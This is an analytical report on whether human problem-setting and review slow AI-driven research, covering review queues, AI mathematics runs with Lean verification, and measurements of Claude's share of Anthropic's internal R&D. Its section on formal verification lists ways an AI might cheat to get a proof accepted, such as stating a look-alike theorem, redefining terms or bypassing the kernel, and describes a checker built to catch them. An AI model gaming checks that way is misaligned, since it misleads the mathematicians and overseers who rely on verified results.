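If AI proposes projects and people approve them, the proposals form a queue. The simplest model has one reviewer, proposals that arrive at random at an average rate λ, and review times that vary randomly around an average of 1/μ. Let W be the average time from a proposal's arrival to its decision. A new proposal finds λW others in the pile on average. The reviewer has to deal with all of them and then with the new one, so W = (λW + 1)/μ, which rearranges to

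average time in the system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate) = 1 / (μ − λ).

For a reviewer who can handle 20 proposals a week:

| Proposals arriving per week | Average time to a decision (weeks) | Average number in the pile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 18 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 19 | 1.0 | 19 |

The review itself takes a twentieth of a week in every row. Going from 10 to 19 arrivals a week almost doubles the reviewer's work, but each proposal then takes ten times as long from arrival to decision. At 20 or more, the backlog grows without limit. It is therefore worth paying reviewers for some idle time, even though it may look like waste to whoever pays them.

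Uneven review times make the wait longer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, used a more general formula, in which the wait before review begins is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time.

Here ρ is the fraction of time the reviewer is busy, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. The simple model has c = 1. Suppose an AI assistant makes the average review 10% faster but doubles c, because a few of its mistakes take a long time to fix. At 10 arrivals a week, the average wait rises from 0.05 to 0.09 weeks. At 19 arrivals a week, it falls from 0.95 to 0.66 weeks, because near full load a small saving in average review time shortens the wait more than the added variation lengthens it.

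Bartolucci and Vivo also found that a reviewer with a long queue should rationally spend less time checking each item, since every minute spent on one delays all the others. For research proposals, this means human approval could become a formality when the queue is longest.

Choosing questions also delays the checking of results, because both tasks wait in the same queue. Suppose one person checks 15 results and approves four new questions a week, and each task takes a twentieth of a week to do. Including the wait, each task is then finished in a week on average. If AI chose the questions instead, each result would be checked in an average of 0.2 weeks, or one working day. Results need checking either way, so the extra four working days of delay come from having a human set the problems.

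Hiring reviewers helps only while they can keep up with the proposals. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, shows that if submissions grow at a steady compound rate and review capacity doesn't, the backlog grows without limit unless the share admitted to review falls towards zero. For example, if submissions start at 20 a week and double every year, a reviewer who can read 20 a week will be able to read only about 3% of them after five years. If AI picks that 3%, people still approve every project, but only from AI's shortlist.

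People who write their own questions don't face this pile. They may leave machines idle, but no stream of proposals can overwhelm them.

### Liang's four kinds of human effort

Queues would be less of a problem if each project needed less human attention. In Liang's model, where a task consists of E small decisions and a fraction ν of them are novel, that attention has four components:

- Specification is telling the agent what to do where it cannot predict what the person wants, which takes effort νE.
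- Verification is inspecting the output, or at least some fixed fraction of it.
- Correction is fixing errors. Liang models them as a random drift away from what the person intended. To keep the drift within a fixed limit, the person has to step in at regular intervals, so a task twice as long needs twice as many interventions.
- Decomposition is breaking the task into pieces that an agent can handle.

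Each component is proportional to E, so the total is too:

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d)E,

where the c terms are the effort per decision spent on verification, correction and decomposition. A better agent lowers these coefficients but leaves the growth linear. Liang calls the sum "essentially bookkeeping" and says that the model assumes the linearity.

The simulations use the same formula with specific numbers. One unit of effort is the work needed to specify one novel decision, and Liang treats 1.0 units per decision as the effort of working without an agent.

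| Simulated case | Novel share of decisions | Human effort per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Low novelty | 10% | 0.38 |
| Medium novelty | 30% | 0.84 |
| High novelty | 80% | 1.99 |
| Medium novelty, more capable agent | 30% | 0.36 |

These ratios follow from the simulations' inputs by simple arithmetic. In the medium case, specification takes 0.30 and verification takes 0.05. The agent gets 24.5% of decisions wrong and each correction takes 2, which adds 0.49 on average and brings the total to 0.84. The simulations are therefore not evidence that real projects behave this way.

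A less obvious consequence, according to Liang, is that effort either grows in proportion to the task's size or doesn't grow at all. But this also depends on the coefficients staying constant. If all of them halved whenever the task became four times larger, effort would grow with the square root of the task's size. Liang concedes that the prediction of either proportional growth or none is the most likely to be wrong.

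Real-world data don't settle whether effort grows linearly either. Liang cites a 2025 trial by the research group METR, in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. That result concerns the size of the coefficient for early-2025 tools. Testing for linear growth would require comparing similar tasks of very different lengths.

### Testing the five assumptions

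The model assumes that decisions are independent of one another and that each is either novel or routine, with a constant share of novel ones. It also assumes that people must inspect the output to verify it, that they know what they want from the start, and that the agent doesn't learn during a task.

The assumption about verification fails wherever a computer can check the answer, as Liang accepts. It also matters less here than in Liang's setting, because most checking would be needed no matter who chose the questions. Of the 0.84 units in the medium case, only the 0.30 for specification could count as problem-setting.

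Real decisions can fall between novel and routine, since an agent may guess correctly 70% of the time. Liang answers that any constant chance of needing a person still produces linear growth, which is true, but the slope can become very small. In another of Liang's simulations, effort per decision falls from 1.05 when the agent can infer nothing about the person's wishes to 0.06 when it can infer 99% of them. For a project of any given size, that 17-fold reduction is likely to matter more than whether growth is linear.

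In exploratory research, people often find out what they want only when they see partial results. This strengthens Liang's conclusion, because the person has to keep reacting as the work goes on. It also means the work has to wait for each reaction, as in the thirty-project chain.

The conclusion would weaken most if AI systems learned during the task. If the share of decisions that were novel fell in inverse proportion to the number already made, a person would have to make about nine of a task's 5,000 decisions instead of 1,500. As of March 2026, Liang knew of no system that learned this way. An agent could get part of the benefit without new training by recording a person's answers and looking them up later, much as the agents in Wang and colleagues' model search old records before asking.

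The independence of decisions is the most important assumption for problem-setting, because a research question is meant to settle many later decisions at once. Liang expects only a constant saving from this, because people discover some of their preferences only when they see what the agent proposes. Someone who asks for a drug that makes retinal cells clear more debris may realise, on seeing the candidates, that they also want it to work as an eye drop.

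Usage data show that one instruction covers several later steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. People made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions, and each prompt set off about ten actions on average. Novices averaged about five actions per prompt and experts 12, which suggests that people who know the subject can settle more with one instruction. But these averages can't distinguish a constant saving from slower-than-linear growth, because they don't show whether the number of actions per prompt rises with the size of the task.

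Suppose a task is a tree of decisions in which each decision opens up ten smaller ones, and a person makes the 11 decisions on the top two levels. Adding another level at the bottom makes the task about ten times larger, but the person still makes 11 decisions. Human effort grows in proportion to the task only if people keep making a fixed share of the decisions at every level.

For problem-setting in the strict sense, Liang's linear growth therefore seems unlikely within a single question. A person who asks whether a theorem is true has nothing more to specify, however long the proof is. Linear growth with the number of questions is much more plausible, since choosing a hundred questions takes roughly a hundred times as much thought as choosing one.

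### Can many people judge at once?

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that today's systems cannot yet do science autonomously, but that autonomy is worth pursuing. One of their reasons is that computation can run in parallel while human judgement "must be applied sequentially", so judgement limits the rate of progress. They make this claim in an appendix they describe as speculative, and offer no measurements for it.

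The claim seems wrong for science as a whole, because thousands of laboratories choose their questions at the same time. Bisht and colleagues themselves write that peer review works partly by averaging diverse and independent judgements, which requires several people to judge the same work separately.

More people also shorten queues when they share one pile of work. If two reviewers who can each handle 20 proposals a week share a pile with 38 arrivals a week, a proposal takes about half a week on average, compared with a full week if each reviewer has a separate pile of 19. The gain shrinks if the reviewers have to coordinate. In Liang's model of teams, the best team size for one large task falls from 100 people without AI to 18 with agents that work ten times faster, because people have to reconcile more output with one another. The task finishes only 1.8 times faster. These figures again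 follow from the model's assumptions, and independent questions need much less coordination than parts of a single task.

The claim is more convincing for a single line of research, where nobody can choose the next question until the last result is in, so thirty people can't make the thirty decisions at once. But if they took shifts so that someone was always on duty and answered within an hour, the chain would take 2.5 days instead of 31.

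Shifts work only if the person on duty already understands the research well enough to decide quickly. Liang points out that an AI system that thinks 100 times faster than a researcher could fit a year of successive insights into a few days because of its speed, not because many copies are running. Adding people doesn't make each person think faster, so if each result takes a day of hard thought to understand, the chain takes 31 days again, however many people are available.

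## What became the slow step in mathematics once AI could find the proofs?

For centuries, mathematicians have been writing down questions they couldn't answer. Thousands of these were ready when AI systems became good at finding proofs, so no system had to wait for a person to think of the next one. In four large runs between December 2025 and October 2026, most of the time went into working out what the systems had achieved.

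### Google's run on 700 Erdős problems

The prolific twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems scattered across his papers. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. In December 2025 Google DeepMind gave Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, the 700 problems the site still listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how many remained at each stage.

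Aletheia took a week to work through 700 of Erdős's problems. Its built-in checker, which evaluates proofs written in ordinary language, passed 212 answers. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed these to 27, which specialists then examined. Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade. Of the other 200, 137 were wrong and 63 were correct proofs, but 50 of the correct proofs established something other than what Erdős had meant. Nine of the remaining 13 problems already had a solution in the literature, so the run produced four new solutions from 700 problems, a yield of 0.6%. The team judged that none of the four would justify a research paper on its own.

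The slowest step for Feng and colleagues was finding out whether a solution was already known and whether it addressed the intended problem. Checking the proofs took less time. At one point they counted nine new solutions, but the count fell to four as they and outside experts found older ones. No solution was dropped from the count because of a mathematical error. One problem was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A 1981 paper had answered another in an offhand remark, apparently without its authors realising that Erdős had posed the problem.

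Some of this work was needed because humans had posed the problems unclearly. Several problems had become too easy because Erdős had misstated them or someone had copied them wrongly. More often, Aletheia used the wrong meaning of a technical term because nobody had given it the definitions on Bloom's site. Including those definitions in the prompt might have prevented many of the 50 misdirected proofs, so that number probably overstates how much work human problem-setting adds. The 137 wrong answers and the search for earlier solutions would have taken as much work no matter who had chosen the problems.

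### Letting AI collect the questions

The Erdős problems already had a curator. *Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger run in which language models also did the curating. They read papers in combinatorics and theoretical computer science, picked out questions the papers left open, searched for later answers, and wrote up each remaining question with the definitions it needed. This produced about 3,800 problems, some of which may overlap.

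Bolzano then worked on each problem for two or four rounds without human guidance. In this system, several AI agents propose proofs and another criticises them. It flagged 485 outputs as promising. The team estimates that 214 of the problems are solved, but the estimate relies partly on AI judgements of whether each proof was sound and answered the question.

The firmest figures come from one of the four collections, 420 questions from papers accepted at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Bolzano flagged 41 outputs, but the team counted only the four that it had checked carefully and that the source papers' authors had confirmed. For two of the four, those authors reviewed only the main idea. The confirmed yield is about 1%, compared with an estimated 6% for the other three collections. The STOC questions may have been harder, or the other counts may be too high.

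People still set these problems by writing in their papers what they wanted to know, but nobody spent time choosing them for this run. The people who posed the problems were also good judges of the results, since someone who has asked a question can usually recognise an answer to it. Zámečník and colleagues say that, even with this help, the remaining bottleneck is assessing whether results are correct, relevant and new. They did not systematically review the outputs that Bolzano did not flag, so they may have missed some solutions.

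### Doing the human work first

Bloom and Tom Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, arranged the work differently in a benchmark they introduced in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). Bloom went through the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026 and picked the 68 conjectures that seemed most difficult and interesting. A solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it. Volunteers had already translated 50 of the conjectures into Lean, a language so precise that a computer can check every step of a proof. Software translated the other 18, and Bloom checked that each translation matched the original problem.

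Five AI models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures (3%), and the other four models solved none. The limit capped the total cost at $20,400 per model.

A program checked the answers, so nobody had to referee them. By contrast, the second round of First Proof, a test using ten unpublished research problems, needed thirty expert referees for 39 submissions, with two or three on each. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would need 1,444 to 2,166 referee reports. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that First Proof's organisers would have to repeat the grading for every new system. Bloom's selection also took expert effort, but it can be reused for any number of models.

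The score is low partly because Bloom chose these 68 problems so that a solution would matter. He had previously criticised the use of his site as a measure of AI progress because many of the problems that AI had solved were obscure and could be solved with small changes to well-known techniques. The score may also understate what the models can do, since a model can find a correct argument and then reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean.

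### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results and put the total cost of the computation that found them at roughly $2,000. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the announcement, in which OpenAI also said that people had prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. OpenAI also ran its models on a much larger set of problems, and on 6 October it released 722 manuscripts reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems.

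The model had attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372 of them, or 9%. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), most received a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. They estimate that each result took about three hours of computation, which they very roughly priced at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem with a result. At least one major result needed more computation than this standard procedure uses.

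OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Fourteen more needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that a separate AI proof-checking system later found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints.

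It is hard to say how much human work went into the release. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had not explained its procedure. Only ten of the proofs came with their prompts. The company may have compiled its 4,000 problems from existing lists in an afternoon, or its staff may have spent months preparing them.

| Run | Where the questions came from | Problems attempted | Outcome | Human work after the run |
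|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, December 2025 | Erdős, through Bloom's website | 700 | 13 answered, 4 of them for the first time | Two rounds of grading and a long literature search |
| Bolzano | AI extracted them from human papers | 3,800 | About 214 solved, mostly an estimate | Screening, then confirmation by the papers' authors |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Bloom chose them individually | 68 | 2 solved by the best model | Almost none |
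| OpenAI, October 2026 | Known open problems | About 4,000 | Full or partial results on 372 | Repairs, and reading that has barely begun |

We can't tell from the success rates which way of choosing problems works best, because the models, the difficulty of the problems and the standards for success all differed. But the runs show that having people choose the questions need not slow machines down when the questions already exist. Erdős spent decades posing his problems, Bloom spent years cataloguing them, and the questions Bolzano took from papers had occurred to mathematicians during other research. The time spent choosing at the start of a run doesn't include that earlier work.

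These runs also did not measure what a system free to choose any question would have found. It might have found something more valuable than an answer to a 1970s conjecture, or it might have produced another 722 manuscripts of theorems that nobody wanted. The runs therefore provide evidence about delay and human working hours, but almost none about missed discoveries.

### What formal verification removes

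Formal verification removes most of the work of deciding whether a proof is correct. Someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows. The reader then has to trust the kernel and the statement of the theorem, but doesn't have to follow the argument.

Formalising a difficult theorem could once take a team of specialists, but with AI it takes much less work. The mathematician Mitchell Taylor uses Lean to check research papers before publishing them. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow. Kevin Buzzard, who introduced the essay, suspected that he would not have believed this in 2024.

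About 45% of OpenAI's 722 papers came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), an essay from Xena, a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean. None of the three withdrawn papers had any. But Xena warns that AI-written code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's release.

The tests matter because an AI under pressure to produce an accepted proof may cheat. It could prove a theorem that merely resembles the right one, redefine a term so that the claim becomes trivial, add the conclusion as an assumption, or bypass the kernel. Comparator, the program that graded FrontierMath Erdős, guards against all of these. It checks that the submitted theorem and every definition it depends on exactly match a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the complete proof through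 the kernel again. Lean has had a bug that could let false proofs through, and may have others, but this risk is much smaller than that of an error in an unchecked hundred-page proof.

Some problems are also hard to state in Lean. Its library, Mathlib, covers much of the undergraduate curriculum and a good deal of graduate mathematics, but many research areas depend on definitions and theorems that nobody has added to it. Adamczewski and Bloom could include only problems whose statements used Mathlib's definitions or short additions to them.

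In a Zulip discussion (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026), Joseph Myers pointed out that having AI systems formalise their own work could help separate the 137 flawed answers in Google's run from the 63 correct ones, but would do much less to show which of the 63 were interesting. Google's team would have had 63 answers to examine instead of 200, but it would still have had to find the 13 that answered Erdős's questions and the four that were new, the step that took longest.

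### Is it the right theorem, and is it new?

A verified proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. Xena counted 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and found that for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a commenter on the social network Mathstodon. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper, which is impressive in itself but is not the conjecture. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main result, but someone who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily be misled.

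Some statements take more work to check than others. OpenAI's results included a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues note that the Lean statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. An expert could check those nine lines in minutes. A theorem about objects that the AI had to define itself would take longer, because any of those definitions could contain a mistake.

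Human problem-setters can do this work before the proof exists, as Bloom did. This takes time at the start, but nobody has to reconstruct the question afterwards. If an AI chose the question, somebody who wanted to use the result would still have to read the formal statement and decide whether it meant what the accompanying paper said.

Lean also cannot show that a theorem is new. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI systems for formal mathematics by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), makes both points and recommends separately assessing a proof's validity, its fidelity to the original problem and its originality. Checking originality takes more than searching for old papers. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without recognising or mentioning the source. Liu reports that after OpenAI's ten results in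 August, researchers suggested that some key ideas may have come from their own unpublished work. Resolving such a dispute takes people who know the field and its recent history.

AI might take over much of the literature search. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 had already found published solutions to ten Erdős problems that the website didn't list as solved. But Bolzano's question collectors also searched for earlier answers, and its team still found rediscoveries among the results.

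### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found while working with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, long perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859 and holds that all the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on a single line. According to Liu, the proof appeared as about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note, without a conventional paper.

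Riemann had posed this question 167 years earlier, so nobody had to spend time choosing it. It is also fairly easy to tell whether the theorem is the intended one, because the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state once Lean has a definition of the zeta function. Mathematicians also knew that the result was new. The proof therefore avoids nearly all the difficulties that slowed Google's team, and the main task left for people is to understand it.

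Understanding the proof could take a long time. Reading all 17 million lines would take almost 24 years at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, 250 days a year. Nobody would try to understand it this way, because much of a formal proof spells out steps that a mathematician would skip. The important ideas may fit into a paper of ordinary length, but somebody has to find them first. The note helps, though it would have to be very good to replace the years of papers and seminars that usually surround a result of this importance.

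Other machine results have been much easier to absorb. In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample, found with Claude's help, to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomial maps. The counterexample was a single explicit map, which others verified by computer within a day, and the mathematician Terence Tao wrote an explanation. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, nine mathematicians verified the argument and explained it. Both results are short enough for a small group of experts to digest, and the problems are famous enough that experts wanted to do that work.

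Most machine proofs will have at most one of these advantages. In September 2026 theHigherGeometer described turning an AI-generated proof of more than a hundred pages into a proper article as a "monumental and thankless effort", and objected that OpenAI had left that work to an outside mathematician. This complaint about credit also helps explain the delay, because a mathematician who spends six months explaining a machine's proof gets less recognition than for proving something new. A long queue of unexplained proofs could therefore form even if there were enough experts to explain them.

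AI can also help explain the proofs. A blogger whom theHigherGeometer quoted in October found most of OpenAI's papers hard to read, even for experts, and expected that understanding and rewriting them would take time. But the blogger also reported that a colleague had asked Claude for a better-written version of one paper and got it. Some of the difficulty in absorbing machine proofs may therefore come from bad writing, which is easy to fix. People would still need to think through the new ideas at their own speed.

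Formalising more mathematics may help less than its supporters hope. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are broadly sympathetic to a large, coordinated effort, but worry about calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible. They think doing it badly would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

The time people spend understanding a proof, like the time they spend checking other results, mostly doesn't count toward the cost of human problem-setting. It does count when a person has to understand the result before choosing the next question, because an AI choosing its own questions could carry on while people caught up.

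In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says he thinks mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers could use them to do all sorts of new things. He takes this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are happy to let AI do the understanding and applying as well, as they are in the autonomous baseline.

Machine proofs already rely on one another before people have absorbed them. Four papers in OpenAI's release cite the release's new result on the zeta function. Another, on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two new results from the same release that nobody had confirmed at the time. Using unconfirmed results is faster than waiting for confirmation, but the withdrawn papers show the risk, since one wrong sign invalidated three manuscripts. Formal verification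 would remove most of that risk if every paper in the chain had complete Lean code.

### How long will the questions last?

*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) is the largest attempt to count the available questions. It collects 12,151 records of research problems from 62 sources, and 93% of them are in mathematics. The number of usable questions is smaller. Sources list 50.7% as open, but Yao and colleagues did not check each one, and another 46% have no current status. Some problems appear more than once.

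Three runs the size of OpenAI's could attempt the entire collection. If 9% of attempts led to a result, as they did for OpenAI, there would be some progress on about 1,100 records, and 11,000 would remain for a better model. The problems that current models can solve run out first. The rest are harder on average, so each further result costs more until a new model can solve another batch.

The list of open Erdős problems has shrunk slowly, even with AI companies paying attention to it. At the end of October 2025, Bloom's site listed 1,105 problems, of which 685 were open. A few months later, the total had grown to 1,179 and about 700 were open, because people had been adding problems from Erdős's papers slightly faster than anyone solved them. By August 2026, 652 were open, a net fall of 33, or 5%, in ten months. At that rate, clearing the list would take more than sixteen years.

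The rate is probably rising. Yao and colleagues also gathered 110 mathematical problems that people or machines resolved in 2026. AI produced the key mathematics for 55 of them, 14 in the first half of the year and 41 between July and September, a sixfold increase in the monthly rate. Since the collection drew partly on public releases of AI solutions, it can't be used to estimate AI's share of all solved problems. Still, the sixteen-year estimate is unreliable because it assumes no further progress in AI.

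A list can also lose its value before every problem on it is solved. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open Erdős problems as the most interesting and difficult, though he called the choice personal. If AI solved those 68, hundreds would remain open, but mathematicians might care much less about the answers.

### Can people write new questions as fast?

People seem to add new problems to the record slowly compared with what AI can now attempt. Among the dated records in *OpenFrontiers*, 869 come from the 2010s and 878 from the 2020s so far, or about 130 a year this decade. Only 28% of the records have a date. If the rest were spread over time in the same way, people would be adding about 460 problems a year, compared with the 372 on which OpenAI reported results in a single release.

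But famous lists leave out most of the questions that mathematicians ask. Many papers end with a question the authors couldn't settle, and Bolzano's collectors found 1,600 such questions in recent preprints from just two fields. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, counted 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026, a rate of nearly 70,000 a year. If just one paper in ten contained a usable open question, they would supply about 7,000 new problems a year, enough for almost two runs the size of OpenAI's. Writing these questions down takes almost no extra work, because mathematicians think of them while working on something else.

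People still seem to formulate most problems themselves. Among the papers that Jin and colleagues examined, 1,225 disclosed using AI to construct proofs and only 146 disclosed using it to formulate problems. The true difference may be smaller, since authors might feel obliged to disclose AI's help with a proof but not a question it suggested. Both uses grew quickly over the period, but problem formulation did not catch up.

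AI systems have begun to choose among existing questions. AutoMath, a program that found the exact value of a previously unknown number in graph theory, searches for open problems by itself, puts them in a queue and picks which to attempt. *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026) contrasts it with systems that rely on people to supply problems. AutoMath still depends on people to publish the questions it chooses from.

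*Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) describes a system that also sets and revises its own intermediate questions. It proved a 2014 conjecture about random triangulations, and when its developers gave it nine Erdős problems that others had already solved, it produced alternative proofs, extensions and new conjectures. Earlier runs that didn't organise the work this way had failed on two of its main targets, but the conditions were different, so the comparison is only suggestive. Setting the intermediate questions counts as execution because a person had chosen the final goal. Producing new conjectures is closer to problem-setting, and a system that produced them in large numbers could replenish the stock of problems at machine speed. People who wanted to keep control of the questions would then have to review its proposals, which would create a queue again.

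Mathematicians could also come up with fewer questions as AI does more of the proving. The questions at the end of a paper come from someone who has spent months with the subject and knows where the method failed. Similarly, Alon's researchers often found a better problem only after getting stuck on the first. A mathematician who hands a conjecture to an AI and gets a verified proof the next morning skips the work in which such questions tend to arise. But mathematicians who no longer spend two years on one proof also have more time to read other people's results and think about what to ask next.

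For now, mathematicians can work on questions that don't depend on the latest machine proof. But if people needed six months to absorb each proof well enough to ask what follows, a chain of thirty projects like the earlier one would take fifteen years, even if the machine found every proof overnight.

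## How much does human direction hold back AI research at AI companies?

Mathematicians could give AI systems questions that had been open for decades. Researchers at AI companies have fewer questions ready, because what they should try next often depends on the last experiment's result. Their work is closer to the chain of thirty projects, in which slow human decisions cause long delays. The most detailed public figures are about Anthropic, which has nevertheless argued that its research could keep accelerating even if people continued to choose the directions.

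### Why direction might be cheap

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* divides the building of a leading AI model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which means deciding what experiments to run and making sense of the results. In both, people increasingly set the goal and Claude works out the method. The essay concludes that writing the code, running the experiment and producing the result now take "almost nothing in human time", though they still use computing power.

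For example, Anthropic regularly gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and tests how much faster the model can make the code run while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that these results depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they shouldn't be read as speedups of real training. Still, the model needs no further help once someone has set the goal and the checks.

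On this account, setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. The essay adds that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If that is how progress happens, the next question is often obvious and choosing it takes little time. Each researcher could then steer far more work, even if Claude never became good at choosing questions.

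The argument is reasonable, but the single-digit figure comes from a sentence that begins with "if", and the company gives no count of hours to support it. Another number in the same essay allows a rough check. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. If execution took no human time and direction took between 1% and 9% of the original time, people would have produced 11 to 100 times as much.

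A researcher who produces four times as much still spends a quarter of the old time on each piece of work. If the essay is right about direction's share, direction accounts for less than nine of those 25 percentage points, so most of the remaining human time must go to something else. Some may go to judging which results to trust and recognising dead ends, which the essay lists among the things people still do better than Claude, or to human code review, which it describes as a new bottleneck.

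### Two researchers and 800 hours of agents

The essay's best example of human direction that does little to slow research is an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. It tested whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may someday have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers.

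Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents then worked on the same problem and closed 97% of the gap by proposing hypotheses, testing them, sharing their findings with one another and trying again. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment.

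Two people working for a week put in about 80 hours, a tenth of what the agents had, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents were better researchers per hour. People also set the problem for the agents, so there is no case in which agents chose their own problem to compare against.

It does show how much work can follow from one human decision. If choosing the problem and writing the rubric took someone a full 40-hour week, that would be less than 5% of the project's total hours, but it could be a much larger share of the calendar time. Ten agents running day and night would finish 800 hours of work in a little over three days, so a week of human preparation would take up about two thirds of the project's duration.

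Anthropic also reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it uses in its products. This may be because methods that work on small models often work less well on large ones, whoever chose the question. It may also be because the rubric people wrote rewarded the agents for closing the gap in the experiment. If the rubric was the cause, someone has to notice what it left out, restate the problem and run the agents again, so human direction would take more time than writing the first rubric did.

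### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic began publishing regular figures on its use of AI in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of AI research and development AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the first measure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, through assistance, collaboration and leadership to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and a person only supervises, which seems to be roughly what Anthropic means when it says Claude "leads".

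To apply the scale, the company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records and messages from July 2026. It sorted them into a tree with 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy assigned the automation level. By this method, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It ran none of the measured work fully autonomously.

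The ratings warrant some caution because the model was rating its own contribution. But to account for the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, any error would have to be very large and to have grown over that period.

The rise is mostly evidence about execution. A task at AL4 starts with somebody's prompt, so Claude could lead 100% of the work while people still chose every question. Only AL5 would exclude people. The index also doesn't measure how long agents wait for the next prompt, so a company where they waited a day each time would score the same as one where they waited a minute.

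The earlier study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions found that people also do most of the planning within a task. The sessions came from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic notes that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That is half a working week, which seems to conflict with the idea that execution takes almost no human time, although the agent may be working unattended for part of it.

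These numbers are limited evidence about a company's own researchers. The study covered only interactive sessions, so it left out the long unattended runs where people plan least. Many planning decisions are also about how to reach a goal the person has already set, which this report counts as execution.

### Eight times the code, twice the progress

The company's models are improving faster, but by less than you would expect from the other figures. If people were directing several times as much work with little loss, the models should be improving several times faster.

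| What grew | Period | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | Second quarter of 2026, compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| Researchers' own estimate of their output | March 2026, compared with having no AI | 4 times |
| Rate of improvement in model capabilities | The year to October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times |

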